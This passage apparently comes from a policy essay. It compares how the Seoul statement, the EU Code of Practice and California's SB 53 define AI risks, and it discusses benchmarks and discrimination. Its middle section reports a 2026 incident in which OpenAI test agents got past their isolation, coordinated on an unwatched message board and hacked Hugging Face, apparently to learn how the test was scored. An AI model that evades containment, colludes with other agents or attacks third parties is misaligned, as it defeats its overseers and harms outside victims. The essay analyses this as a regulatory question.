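Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on a general ability index, and *w* is the weight the visitor gives to ability. Suppose one model has a safety score of 90 and an ability score of 60, and another has 60 and 20. With *w* at 0, the first model leads by 90 to 60. With *w* at 0.5, the first scores √(90 × 40) = 60 and the second scores √(60 × 80) ≈ 69, so the order reverses. The adjustment is a sensible warning about capable models, but it uses the same *c* for all four risks. A model that was very good at programming but poor at chemistry would therefore still lose marks for CBRN.

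The grade for loss of control is based on a single benchmark of multiple-choice questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival. A model that misled its testers about its aims would score well. The benchmark does not test whether models copy themselves or try to get past a monitor.

Emmerson and colleagues say plainly that their scores don't measure legal compliance, but some users may miss this. Of the 21 people they surveyed who had explored the website, 20 said they understood what the score represented, and only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

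### The breach of Hugging Face

Definitions are easier to compare when applied to a real event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face's systems. Soares had described a single agent, but METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted about 1,200. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

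Nobody used these agents to make a weapon, and breaking into another company's computers isn't replication unless the agents also copied themselves there and kept the copies running. The remaining category is evasion of oversight, which the three texts treat very differently.

Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement best fits what the agents did, though this classification has no legal consequences. The paragraph covers a capability or propensity to evade oversight, including by circumventing safeguards, and the agents showed both when they got past the isolation OpenAI had set up. The message board is better evidence of evasion than the break-in, because an agent can attack a third party while its overseers watch every step.

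**The Code of Practice.** Two of the four specified risks could apply, but "loss of control" fits better than "cyber offence". Loss of control covers a failure to direct a model as well as a failure to shut it down. OpenAI failed to direct the agents, although it later moved to contain them. Cyber offence means the risk of "enabling" large-scale attacks, and its main examples concern malicious people who get help from a model. No such person was involved here. A careful company would still use the incident in its assessment of both risks.

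The Code's reporting rules are more specific than either definition. If a signatory's model leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates that discovery to 20 July, so the first report would have been due by 25 July. The signatory must also send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

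OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that a break-in that causes none of the harms listed in the AI Act isn't a serious incident, so no deadline applies. The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act's list of harms that make an incident serious doesn't include a cybersecurity breach as such. It isn't clear whether the Code's drafters widened the Act's definition deliberately or overlooked the conflict.

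Even if that argument succeeded, the event would count as a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A signatory must take near misses into account when it identifies its model's risks. It may also have to reassess its whole safety framework if one suggests that those risks are unacceptable. (Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches a model under test at all, but OpenAI accepted these commitments when it signed the Code.)

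California's SB 53 includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight in its definition of catastrophic risk, so it covers this type of breach. But the breach had far fewer than 50 victims and, as far as anyone has reported, caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It could still show that a catastrophic risk exists, even though it was not a catastrophe itself.

OpenAI would have to report the incident only if the agents used "deceptive techniques" against it to get round its controls or monitoring, and if this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The greater risk is plausible when about 700 agents attack together, but the deception is harder to establish. Agents that disguised their messages or gave false accounts of their work would probably count as deceptive, but those that only used a board nobody was watching broke the rules without deceiving anyone. The exemption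 for tests of deception shouldn't apply, because this was a test of hacking.

The Seoul statement names the event correctly but requires nothing. The Code has two possible names for it and probably requires a report within days. Under SB 53, the answer depends on whether the agents hid what they were doing. That seems the wrong test for an attack on another company, since Hugging Face suffered the same breach either way.

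### Which dangers reached the lists

A law could misrepresent what researchers know about AI even if every category kept its original meaning, because drafters also choose which dangers to include. Critics say that safety researchers' concerns displaced concerns about discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights.

Deepak P. explains why less visible harms are easy to neglect. A job applicant whom software rejects because of her race may never learn the reason, so she can't complain about it or prove it. The remedy would be transparency about a system's code and training data, the goals its developers gave it, and the reasons for each decision. Tests for weapons or replication provide none of this. The essay's prediction looks better supported now than when it came out, because a year later the Code's drafters moved discrimination off their main list.

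Hacker and colleagues point out that the Code mentions fundamental rights as a type of risk, and includes the ability to infringe them seriously among the capabilities that companies should consider. But its list of four specified risks mentions rights only briefly, under manipulation. A company may still identify discrimination as a systemic risk of its model, though Hacker and colleagues doubt that many will.

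They also argue that discrimination can be systemic in something like the term's original, financial sense. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects a certain applicant 20 per cent of the time. If she applies to ten employers with ten unrelated tools, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is

0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it gives each of them the same answer, the chance is one in five. No single employer has behaved any worse, but she can no longer find a job by trying elsewhere.

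An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the source of SB 53, two of which, Encode and the Secure AI Project, campaign on AI safety. The groups chose the bill's subject, but this doesn't show that they kept other subjects out of law, because a legislature that passes a bill about catastrophes can still pass another about discrimination.

Defenders of the European list reply, as the Code's drafters did, that the term "systemic risk" was always meant to cover dangers specific to the most capable models. This is a good reading of the Act, and Hacker and colleagues reluctantly accept a version of it.

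The reply works less well for the applicant with ten rejections. Her problem comes from how many employers use the model, and they may well choose it because it is the most capable. The Act's definition mentions a model's reach, and the Code lists reach among the characteristics that can make a risk systemic. A company with a very widely used model would therefore find it somewhat hard to justify leaving discrimination out of its assessment.

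The defenders also argue that other laws cover the rest, which is partly true. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on fundamental rights. But it doesn't apply to a model that a company sells directly to employers. The AI Act's rules for recruitment software would apply, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. Until then, a job applicant has to rely on data-protection and discrimination law, and under both she would first need to suspect that something had gone wrong.

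Safety researchers' concerns have displaced very little in the benchmarks that companies publish most often. Prandi and colleagues found 56,249 questions about discriminatory bias, 17 about CBRN capabilities and none about evasion or replication. However, one benchmark supplies 96.4 per cent of the bias questions, and it mostly reflects Western ideas of which groups face prejudice. The study's list of capabilities also omits the Code's entry on infringing fundamental rights, so the study could not have found a gap there.

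The drafters deliberately left discrimination off the list of specified risks and published their reasons. Reversing that decision wouldn't necessarily require a new Code. When a signatory lists the risks its model might pose, it must consider relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. If the panel published evidence that one widely used model was rejecting the same applicants everywhere, every signatory would have to consider it.
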